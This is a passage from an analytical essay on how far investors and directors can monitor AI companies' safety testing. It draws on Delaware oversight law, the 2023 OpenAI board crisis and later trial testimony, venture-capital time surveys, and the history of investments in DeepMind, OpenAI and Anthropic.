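| Telling the investor what they learn | Usually allowed if the investor had a right to fill the seat | Usually allowed, subject to confidentiality |

An observer can speak more openly for the investor than a director can. If the fund thinks Larkfield should delay a model for the public's sake, its observer can tell the board so. But the directors don't have to respond, and the observer has no vote to trade for a promise of better testing.

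### The duty to monitor

Directors also have a duty to try to find out whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such problems to them. They can breach the duty by having no such system, or by consciously ignoring the problems reported through it.

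These claims are very hard to win because shareholders must show bad faith, which means roughly that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness or a terrible outcome isn't enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

Two later cases applied the duty to product safety. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had safety manuals, and government inspectors visited its plants. But according to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and had no procedure requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received reports of contamination that never reached the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the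 case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only food.

The Court of Chancery followed this reasoning in its 2021 decision on Boeing. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that managers told the directors about safety only when they chose to. They also alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the main claims against the directors to proceed.

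In both cases, the judges were deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Neither court found after a trial that the directors had broken the law. The Blue Bell case later settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million.

Directors of an AI company could reasonably conclude from these cases that they need a safety committee, scheduled reports and a rule that managers must tell the board when they skip a test. Anthropic's board, for example, has a safety and risk committee. But a board can meet its duty and still not know that a test was skipped. If Larkfield's directors received a safety report every quarter and had no reason to doubt it, a court would probably dismiss a claim against them even if the report left out the biology trial.

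The comparison with Boeing is also weaker for a company whose testing policy is voluntary, because federal regulators set detailed rules for food and aircraft. Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to monitor business risks when the company broke no law. If no law required Larkfield to run its five-day trial or follow its own policy, a shareholder would struggle to bring a *Caremark* claim over a failure to do so.

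The threat of a lawsuit might still help an investor by changing what the board writes down. Shareholders in both cases used Delaware's inspection law to get company records before suing, and Blue Bell's board minutes helped its shareholders because they showed so little discussion of food safety. Minutes are still open to inspection, so an investor who has not waived the right to inspect them could find out whether the board had discussed safety testing at all.

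### Why a director may still learn little

Managers write most of what directors read. Suppose Larkfield's board meets for three hours four times a year, and its July meeting is the first since the new model came out. The directors receive 60 pages on sales, hiring, cash and the next funding round. One page on products gives the model's release date, 14 May. The fund's director is entitled to ask for the memo about the biology trial but doesn't know it exists.

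The chief executive may not know either, and could honestly tell the meeting that testing went well. Even a director who asks specifically about the biology trial is asking in July, about two months after customers started using the model.

A director can make up for some of this by talking to staff between meetings. Many founders dislike that, and an investor's director has to get on with them for years. The director's vote also counts for less when other investors want a fast release.

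A startup's board tends to change as the company raises money. Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko's *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020) tracks the boards of several thousand venture-backed US startups. At the start, a typical board had four members and the entrepreneurs controlled it. By the close of a company's second financing, the typical board also had an independent director, who held the deciding vote between the founders and the investors. The study covers who sat on these boards, so it can't show how much the directors knew about the company's products.

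For a safety-minded investor, an independent director's views on safety may matter as much as those of the investor's own director. Suppose Larkfield's board began with two founders and one director from its first investor. If later funding rounds add two directors from new investors and two independents, the first investor's director goes from one vote in three to one in seven. That director can still inspect records alone but needs three allies to make the board order a regular report on skipped tests. The first investor may even lose the seat, since new investors often renegotiate who gets one.

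A large fund can avoid this problem by taking control. In a case Fan and Nguyen cite, the venture firm New Enterprise Associates obtained more than 65 percent of a startup's stock and controlled its board. Few safety-minded investors could afford to do this at a leading AI company.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board in 2023 should have been a good place from which to monitor safety. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors were supposed to serve the nonprofit's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. They did not represent the investors. One earlier director had joined under the terms of a philanthropic grant in 2017.

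OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GeekWire reports that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then directors, later testified that they had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Zilis, also a director then, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

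Sam Altman, the chief executive, disputed how much this mattered. He described ChatGPT as a "research preview" that used existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months. But he acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the board about this release. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the earlier discussions were enough.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a mistake that matters little in a research tool can matter a great deal at that scale. The technology was not new, and if OpenAI had already tested the underlying model, adding a simple chat interface might have seemed a small step. But a board that had known about the launch could at least have asked what would happen if the product became popular.

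There is more disagreement about OpenAI's safety processes. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about them several times, and that the directors could therefore hardly tell how well the processes were working. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, replied that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the matter. According to OpenAI, the firm concluded that the old board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or security. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

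These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Directors could stop trusting a chief executive partly because of what he told them about safety reviews, without believing any particular product was dangerous. But without the full report, outsiders can't tell how the law firm dealt with Toner's claim.

Musk's lawyers raised the issue again at the 2026 trial, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of OpenAI's main model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert they had hired, testified that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra explains that he was asked to assume the allegation was true. His answer is therefore not evidence that it happened.

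The trial did not settle any of these questions. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed his claims without deciding their merits. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal. No court has therefore accepted or rejected the former directors' sworn testimony. Some of the witnesses also had reasons to take a side, since Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman and Zilis has close ties to Musk.

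Still, other testimony is consistent with Toner's claim that managers routinely left directors uninformed, which Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) also reports. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Her testimony is useful because she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to explain its decision.

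The directors got much of their information from a few insiders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified in a 2025 deposition that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo that relied largely on screenshots from Murati. Other directors might never have seen this material if the board had not included a senior employee willing to criticize his boss.

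OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave, according to Fan and Nguyen, and he was back within five days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that employees and major suppliers with a stake in an AI company's profits can push it away from its mission even when ordinary shareholders can't.

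### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor but had no board seat. Its first $1 billion, in 2019, came with approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as mergers, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure, according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire describes. Investors voted in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft's 85 percent share gave it an effective veto. None of the decisions that GeekWire lists concerned releasing a model or firing the chief executive.

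Microsoft had almost no warning that the board would fire Altman. GeekWire reports that Murati called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella believes Sam Altman was fired out of jealousy* reports Nadella's testimony that he learned of the firing only after the fact. Both accounts may be right, since the board had made its decision by the previous night. Nadella also testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the board's public statement.

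Over the next few days, Microsoft had a great deal of influence. Altman discussed possible new directors with its executives by text message. GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his advice.

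A lawyer for Musk asked Nadella why none of the directors he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and had wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from falling apart. That was a reasonable priority for an investor whose most important AI supplier was close to collapse, but it also means a safety-minded shareholder could not have relied on Microsoft to use its influence for safety.

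Microsoft became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board at the end of November 2023. It previously had no insight into the board, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board*. It gave up the role in July 2024, telling OpenAI in a letter that it had seen "significant progress" by the new board and no longer considered its limited role necessary.

Antitrust concerns may also have contributed to Microsoft's decision to give up its observer seat. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the move removed a possible point of contention with regulators concerned about the two companies' close relationship. OpenAI had reportedly planned to give Apple an observer seat too, but after Microsoft left, it decided to have no observers. It said it would find a new way to inform partners such as Microsoft and Apple and investors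 such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. The information those investors now receive depends on what OpenAI chooses to share and any contracts they have with it.

Microsoft had a more direct view of safety through a deployment safety board it shared with OpenAI. This group, which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, had members from both companies and reviewed powerful new models before release. Because it reviewed individual models, its members were much more likely than a shareholder to hear that a particular test had not happened.

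Even this group could miss things. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before the safety board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first disputed his account, then confirmed that it had run the test without prior review.

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes how OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed review. Neither Altman nor the company's president, Greg Brockman, mentioned it during a six-hour board meeting. An employee stopped one of the directors in the hallway as the director was leaving and told them about it.

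## How much time and expertise can an investor bring?

An investor who lives in another country and has other commitments will have few hallway encounters like the one that alerted OpenAI's directors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, described the problem in a podcast interview, Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026).

Anthropic had recently held back its Claude Mythos Preview model, which the podcaster Brink Lindsey describes in *AI psychology with Jack Lindsey* as "deemed too dangerous to release to the public". Manifold's host, the physicist Steve Hsu, asked Tallinn whether he had played a role in the delay. Tallinn said "not directly", because Anthropic's board had grown with the company and each stakeholder had "less and less voice". Events also moved too fast to follow easily "unless you're in town", and he usually wasn't. He was about to leave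 for Estonia and then Tokyo.

Tallinn's answer is evidence that a well-connected early investor had trouble keeping up. It doesn't show that Anthropic kept anything from him, because Hsu didn't ask whether he had seen any test results for Mythos. Hsu also said he thought Tallinn had a permanent observer seat on Anthropic's board. Tallinn didn't confirm or dispute this, so it is unclear whether he had one.

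Tallinn said he had turned down a full board seat. He saw it as a conflict of interest that would have interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that has called for a pause in advanced AI development. Other safety-minded investors who campaign may also have to choose between learning more about a company and speaking freely. Tallinn told Manifold that he doesn't think he can make an AI company do something it doesn't want to do.

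Few investors are better prepared than Tallinn. He has worked on AI risk for about 17 years and says he has pretty good relationships with the leaders of all the top AI companies. But he hadn't spoken to Sam Altman for about two years and said he had little visibility into OpenAI. Most backers have less expertise than Tallinn, and many have no more time than he does.

### How investors spend their hours

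Researchers have studied how venture capitalists, who invest for a living, spend their working time, and much of what they found probably applies to wealthy individuals too. For *What Do Venture Capitalists Do?* (1989), Gorman and Sahlman mailed a questionnaire to about 100 venture capitalists in December 1984. The 49 who replied worked at firms that managed roughly 40 percent of the industry's money. They spent about half their time on companies they had already backed, typically nine, and sat on the boards of five. Each year they spent about 80 hours visiting each of those five companies and 30 hours on the phone with it.

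The time investors spent with a company depended heavily on their role. Lead investors who had been there from the start spent a little over two hours a week in direct contact with the company. Other early investors spent about 45 minutes a week. Those who joined at a later stage attended one four-hour meeting a quarter. These figures exclude time spent reading reports or asking other people about the company, so the true totals were somewhat higher.

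The survey asked what services the respondents provided, but not how they divided these hours between tasks. They tended to rank help with raising more money first, followed by planning strategy and recruiting managers. Checking whether a product was safe doesn't appear on the list, even among the answers respondents wrote in.

*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016), a much larger survey, found a similar pattern 30 years later. It covered 889 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. They worked an average of 55 hours a week, including 18 with companies they had backed and 22 on networking and looking for new deals. The typical respondent held five board seats, so even if all 18 hours went to those five companies, each got less than four hours a week.

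The two surveys disagree about late-stage investors. In the newer one, they reported being in touch with their companies about as often as early-stage investors did, and 60 percent of all respondents reported contact at least weekly. The 1984 finding of quarterly meetings may therefore be out of date. But a weekly contact can be a five-minute call, and investors have some reason to overstate their own diligence.

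An individual investor who spends 20 hours a week on monitoring, 50 weeks a year, has 10 hours a year for each of 100 companies. A hundred is a lot for one person, but holdings accumulate. *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), a later summary of the Gompers survey, reports that the average venture firm makes four new investments a year. An individual who matched that pace for six years would have 24 companies.

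The table shows how many hours a company would get from an investor each year, and how many of them would go to safety if the investor spent a tenth of that time on it. The one-tenth share is an assumption, and probably a generous one for an ordinary fund, which also has to deal with cash, hiring and the next funding round. A safety-minded investor might well spend half the time on safety, which would multiply the last column by five.

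| Investor | Hours per company per year | Hours on safety at one-tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Lead investor in the 1984 survey | 110 | 11 |
| Other early investor in the 1984 survey | 39 | 3.9 |
| Late-stage investor in the 1984 survey | 16 | 1.6 |
| Individual with 1,000 hours and 24 companies | 42 | 4.2 |
| Individual with 1,000 hours and 100 companies | 10 | 1 |

AI companies often publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the model's abilities and how the company tested it. A system card can run to well over 100 pages. At three minutes a page, a 150-page card takes seven and a half hours to read. If a company releases a major model every three months, reading its cards takes 30 hours a year, three times what the investor with 100 companies has for everything the company does. Those hours would also yield only public information.

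The companies have had little reason to slow down. Tallinn said that a company with a capable system had to release it as quickly as possible to build revenue and attract investment. He saw the Mythos delay as the first serious exception.

Stronger legal rights don't necessarily lead an investor to check more. *Advice and Monitoring in Venture Finance*, a study of 14 European venture capitalists and 74 companies, distinguishes advice, which suits the founders' interests, from monitoring, which may go against them. Investors with more control over a company and larger claims on its cash gave more advice, but they didn't monitor more intensively. The number of companies in an investor's portfolio strongly affected both. The study is small, but it suggests that an investor who negotiates for access also needs to set aside time to use it.

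Directors with several seats have the same problem. Adekoya reports that Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz sat on the boards of four AI startups: Mistral AI, Luma AI, Sesame AI and Periodic Labs. If each board worked like Larkfield's, with four meetings a year and 60 pages of papers per meeting, the director would have 16 meetings to attend and 960 pages to read a year. A full-time investor can manage that in a quiet year, but it gets much harder if two of the companies have serious incidents in the same week.

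The Gompers survey excluded people who invest their own money and family offices that manage rich people's wealth, so some of its figures may not apply to them. Wealthy individuals don't have to raise a new fund every few years or keep looking for deals, which could free up many hours. But they often have a company or foundation to run, and they may not have the junior staff who do some of the monitoring at venture firms. The gap between lead investors and the rest very likely applies to them too, because a company has less reason to make time for someone who owns 2 percent of it.

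### Does it matter where the investor lives?

Tallinn's remark about being out of town fits some unusually good evidence about investors' visits. The effect of these visits is hard to measure because investors may simply visit the companies they expect to do well. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, avoids this problem by studying new airline routes. A new route makes a company easier to visit after the investor has already chosen it, and usually opens for reasons unrelated to the company.

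Their data covered 22,986 venture-backed American companies between 1977 and 2006. In 1,131 cases, a new route cut the round trip between a company and its lead investor by an average of about two hours. The researchers compared these companies with others whose travel times hadn't changed, adjusting for economic booms at either end of the route. The companies that became easier to reach produced 3.1 percent more patents, and other patents cited theirs 5.8 percent more often. They were also slightly more likely to go public or find a good buyer.

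Shorter journeys for the other investors made much less difference. The researchers also surveyed 306 venture capitalists, and almost 90 percent said they would visit a company more often if there were a direct flight. Respondents agreed that a direct flight would help them understand the state of their companies better.

If saving two hours of travel can have a measurable effect, living in Estonia while the company is in San Francisco probably matters a good deal. Video calls, which were rare for most of the period studied, may have reduced the disadvantage. They work well for prepared presentations, but they don't give an investor the chance to talk with engineers they happen to meet at the office.

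The study measured patents and sales, not safety. It found that closer involvement by investors made companies more innovative, which at a capability-focused startup could mean more powerful models sooner. A safety-minded investor who flies in every month to help recruit engineers and find customers may be speeding up the work they fear, unless they spend a good part of each visit asking about safety tests.

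### Telling a strong test from a weak one

Suppose Larkfield's investor does find the time and persuades the company to share a test result. The testers asked the model 20 times for help with one dangerous laboratory step, and it never gave a useful answer. Twenty attempts are too few to show much. A model that gave a useful answer 14 percent of the time would still give none in about one of every 20 such tests, so the testers can't rule out that rate by the usual 95 percent standard. Someone who asked such a model ten times would have a 78 percent chance of getting at least one useful answer. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a useful answer.

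Anyone who knows some statistics and has the number of attempts can do that calculation in a few minutes. Other weaknesses take specialist knowledge to notice.

| What to check | A weak test | A stronger test | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 20 | Several hundred | A statistician |
| Version of the model | An early one, or only one trained to refuse dangerous requests | The version customers will get, with and without its refusals | A machine-learning engineer |
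| Help given to the model | A single plain question | Search tools, repeated tries and extra training on the task | A machine-learning engineer |
| The questions | Textbook facts the model may have memorized | Unpublished problems from real laboratory work | A biologist |
| Comparison | None | Novices using the model against novices using only a search engine | Someone who runs experiments on people |

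It matters which version of the model Larkfield tested, because a model that declines every dangerous question may still contain the answers, and users often find ways around refusals. If Larkfield tested only the version trained to refuse, its result shows how well the refusals held up against its own testers but gives little information about what happens once someone gets past them.

No single expert can judge every row of the table. A biologist who can tell whether a model's answer would work in a laboratory may not know whether the engineers gave the model enough help. A test of whether a model can break into computers needs a security researcher. An investor who made their money in software might be able to judge two or three of the rows, and one who made it in property might not be able to judge any.

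A company could write "The model passed our biological safety evaluation" about either kind of test, and the statement would be true even of the 20 attempts.

### Trusting the founders and each other

Most investors deal with technical uncertainty by judging the people in charge. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 95 percent of venture firms called the management team an important factor in choosing investments, and 47 percent called it the most important. Before a deal, the average firm spent 118 hours investigating the company and called 10 references. Almost half of the respondents said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling.

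Judging a company by its founders is reasonable when it has just started, because there may be nothing else to judge. When Larkfield's first investors were deciding whether to invest, neither the model it released on 14 May nor the tests for it existed. The investors could learn from references whether the founders were honest and able, but not that a contractor would postpone a trial years later, or how a head of product they had never met would respond.

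A founder who talks seriously about the dangers of AI may not be a safer choice. Tallinn is pretty sure that many AI company leaders who talk this way believe what they say. But he said that acknowledging the risk also makes leaders more credible to their own staff, many of whom take it seriously, and so makes it easier to hire talented people. He suggested that Mark Zuckerberg had to pay so much for AI researchers partly because he had dismissed the danger.

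If Tallinn is right, an investor learns less from such statements than it seems, because a founder who doesn't believe them also has good reason to make them. A founder's sacrifices for safety, such as a delayed launch or a lost contract, are better evidence, but the investor has to know about them. Being friends with a founder doesn't establish that the company works safely either. Tallinn said he doesn't find it difficult to be friends with people whose work worries him. An investor who is friends with the chief executive can reach them by phone, which is valuable, but may be slower to ask for the test logs.

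Investors also rely on other investors. The venture firms in the Gompers survey shared 65 percent of their investments with other firms on average, and about 20 percent of their deals came from other investors' referrals. A third of the firms said they shared deals mainly to bring in expertise they lacked. When choosing a partner, 73 percent considered its expertise important and 65 percent looked for one they had succeeded with before.

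Investors can sensibly share the work as long as somebody does each part. Suppose a large fund led Larkfield's last round and spent its 118 hours on the accounts, the market and the founders. A smaller fund relied on the large one. The safety-minded investor bought 2 percent, assuming that two professional firms must have asked how Larkfield tests its models. A year later, a new investor sees a well-known safety advocate among the shareholders and assumes that someone has looked into safety. Nobody has asked about the biology trial, even though each investor has behaved fairly sensibly.

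The lead investor's views matter because smaller investors rely on its checks. Adekoya reports that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has called AI safety regulation a "negative, risk-aversion frame". Someone can oppose regulation and still want a company to test its products carefully, but a safety-minded investor who follows a fund with those views into a deal should ask what the fund checked.

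### Specialists, small portfolios and hired experts

Healthcare investors show that a fund can organize itself around technical judgment. The 88 firms in the Gompers survey that invested only in healthcare were the one group that didn't overwhelmingly put the management team first. They considered about 78 companies for each one they backed, compared with 151 at firms specializing in information technology, and took longer to investigate each deal. They were also more likely to have part-time partners with specialized skills, such as medical school professors.

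Healthcare firms were also less willing to negotiate over board control than over any other term, while technology firms ranked it in the middle. AI investors could copy all of this, with biologists and security researchers in place of the professors.

However, healthcare investors have a stronger financial reason to pay for this expertise. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until regulators have reviewed its trials, so a fund that misjudges the science loses its money. Larkfield, by contrast, skipped a voluntary trial and had paying customers the same day. An AI fund that hired biologists might make the world safer without earning anything extra for its investors. A wealthy individual who invests partly for safety reasons is freer to accept that.

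Such a person could also hold fewer companies. With three companies instead of 100, 1,000 hours would allow about 333 hours for each instead of 10. That is about eight working weeks, three times what lead investors reported spending on each company in 1984. The investor would have time to read every system card, visit regularly and get to know the people who run the tests.

The drawback is financial risk. Firms in the Gompers survey said that 24 percent of their investments lost money and 9 percent returned more than ten times the money invested. An investor with only three companies has a good chance of missing the big winners. Someone who wants both the profits and the oversight could own a small piece of many startups and watch two or three closely, though they would have to pick the right ones to watch.

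Hiring help is expensive for a small investor but cheap for a very large one. The notes to Tallinn's interview include a recruitment notice from Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for training and evaluating AI models. The notice lists a salary of $500,000 for an engineer to build tests for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior the model's developers didn't intend. Two people at that salary would cost $1 million a year, which is less than 1 percent of a $130 million stake but half of a $2 million stake in Larkfield. Several small investors would therefore have to share one expert or pay for a few days at a time.

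The standard investors' agreement would let a hired expert read whatever Larkfield shares with the investor. If Larkfield shares only its system card, the expert can still see what is missing from it. The investor could then ask how many attempts the testers made, which version they tested, and whether the biologists ever came, instead of asking whether the model is safe.

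## What did safety-minded backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic learn and change?

Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, Dustin Moskovitz and a few others have invested in leading AI companies over the past 15 years or so, partly because they feared what those companies might build. They have said a fair amount in public about the companies' leaders and plans, but very little about safety tests or incidents. It is also hard to find a decision at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic that they clearly changed.

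They may still have had influence. Conversations between investors and founders usually leave no public trace, and an investor who changes a founder's mind has good reason to keep quiet about it. But anyone thinking of investing for the same reasons has to go by what is known.

### DeepMind

Tallinn began to worry about AI in March 2009, after spending four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead traces Tallinn's concern to his investment in DeepMind. But DeepMind didn't exist until 2010, so if Semafor is right, Tallinn was already worried when he invested.

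In an earlier interview with Hsu, he said he wanted a voice in AI companies and wanted to displace investors who didn't care about the danger. He also tried to remain a small investor, to avoid speeding the companies up. These aims conflict to some extent, because a small investor displaces little other money and usually gets few rights.

Tallinn's stake in DeepMind was small. His fund skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 percent. He has corrected the impression some accounts give that he helped launch the company. Semafor describes him as a DeepMind board member.

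Musk, another early investor in DeepMind, said in a 2014 television interview that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to earn a return. A small stake may have been enough for that modest aim. DeepMind's best-known system at the time played old Atari video games, and nobody was testing such systems for help with pathogens. An investor could mainly learn how ambitious the founders were and how fast their research was moving.

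Tallinn also got to know Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, in about 2011, and told Hsu in 2026 that he has a lot of respect for Hassabis. But there is no well-known case of DeepMind dropping or delaying a project because Tallinn or Musk asked it to.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which ended both men's rights as shareholders. Someone with 1 percent can't stop a sale that the other owners want. Musk may have used what he learned from watching DeepMind when he co-founded a competitor, OpenAI, which Kahn describes as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind.

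As part of the sale, Google reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology. This could have been a very good result for the early backers, since the board would have kept overseeing DeepMind after they sold their shares. But Google didn't publish the board's members or findings, so outsiders can't tell what it reviewed or whether it ever stopped anything. Tallinn may have helped get the promise if he was a director at the time, but he probably had no way to enforce it once he had sold his shares.

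Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in 2023. Three years later, Tallinn told Hsu he was "pretty sure" that much of Hassabis's effort went into navigating Google's internal politics, which any well-informed outsider might also have guessed.

### OpenAI's grant

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so its early backers were donors. One was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker that Moskovitz chairs. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why it recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years.

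OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal, under which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy said openly that it was paying for this role, and it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money. It hoped to increase the amount of safety research inside and outside OpenAI, form relationships with leading researchers, and be well placed to respond if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years. It had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because some breakthroughs might be safer if kept secret.

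Karnofsky had unusually good access to OpenAI. He planned to visit about once a week, while the late-stage investors in the 1984 survey attended four meetings a year. He also lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Someone who lives with a company's researchers can hear things that no contract would entitle him to, but he may also find it harder to judge their work critically.

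Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant every year and ask whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did. The most informative later account is a reply in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, by someone who had looked at correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. This person wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The writer wasn't sure what could legally be made public, and added that it is generally hard to show what a single director changed.

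This friendly, second-hand account describes what Karnofsky tried to do more than what came of it. It is still plausible, because a director who keeps raising a subject can make others prepare for it. But the account doesn't identify any model OpenAI held back or any test OpenAI added.

Karnofsky may have had more effect on OpenAI's structure. By 2019, the nonprofit had raised about $130 million of the $1 billion it had hoped for, so it created a for-profit company that could take money from investors but stayed under the control of the nonprofit's board. Karnofsky was a director with special responsibility for governance, so he very likely had a say in this arrangement, which later gave the board the power to fire Sam Altman. But it isn't publicly known who proposed which terms, and the board might have chosen the same structure without him.

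People also disagree about whether the grant sped up OpenAI's work. The person who had talked to Karnofsky thought there was practically no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More likely, OpenAI would have looked for investors a little sooner, or its other donors would have given more.

Another participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* replied that AI research depends partly on luck, and that money buys more attempts. In this person's example, each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a very impressive model. If OpenAI's $130 million included the whole $30 million grant, the grant would have raised the number of attempts from 100 to 130, and the chance of at least one success from about 63 percent to 73 percent.

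The 1 percent figure is invented, and the example assumes that nobody would have replaced the missing money. The first writer, who had been on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, considered the example a bad analogy. Vicarious had raised money with a good story and smaller successes along the way. Still, $30 million was nearly a quarter of what OpenAI had raised by 2019, so it is hard to be sure that the grant made no difference.

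Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the grant gave OpenAI Open Philanthropy's endorsement as well as its money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A participant in the online discussion remembered the deal as much more casual, with Altman inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and not minding if it declined. Even so, Hoffman could be right about the endorsement, because a safety-minded researcher considering a job at OpenAI in 2017 might well have taken the grant as a recommendation.

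By the time Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the Amodeis and several colleagues had left the company to found Anthropic. Some of them, including Dario Amodei, had reportedly told individual OpenAI directors that they were worried about Altman's behavior. If Karnofsky was one of those directors, his position gave him early warning of the distrust that led the board to fire Altman in November 2023, but he was no longer on the board by then.

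Open Philanthropy had made a grant, so it was left with no stake in OpenAI after the money was spent and Karnofsky left the board. Having no shares that would gain value if OpenAI released a model early also made it a more independent monitor than an ordinary investor.

Kahn calls Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI too, but this seems to be a mistake. Semafor, which interviewed Tallinn, reports that he offered to pay for safety research but in the end didn't put any money in, though he did meet regularly with Amodei and others.

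### Tallinn and Moskovitz at Anthropic

During the pandemic, Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company, and contacted him immediately. Tallinn then led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Semafor reports that he was "of two minds" about it, because he liked the idea of a company focused on safety but worried that another competitor might speed up AI development. Leading this round is hard to reconcile with remaining a small investor, unless most of the $124 million came from other people.

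Tallinn believes that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much from venture funds, perhaps at a better price, but didn't want investors' desire for profit to play a big part in the company's early strategy. If he is right, the safety-minded backers helped mainly by not pressing for revenue, an influence that would be almost impossible to see from outside.

Tallinn wanted a director who would represent his worries. He didn't take a board seat himself but argued for Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run MIRI. Muehlhauser joined the board, which is the clearest case of Tallinn getting something he asked for. But Muehlhauser could raise Tallinn's concerns in meetings without Tallinn learning any more about the company's tests.

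In April 2023, two years after the first round, Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded hadn't signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

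Tallinn complained of "a dissonance between privately being concerned" and publicly avoiding any steps that would address the problem. He noticed this because his contacts let him know what the companies' leaders said in private, but they didn't enable him to get the leaders to act on it. He didn't accuse Anthropic of hiding test results from him.

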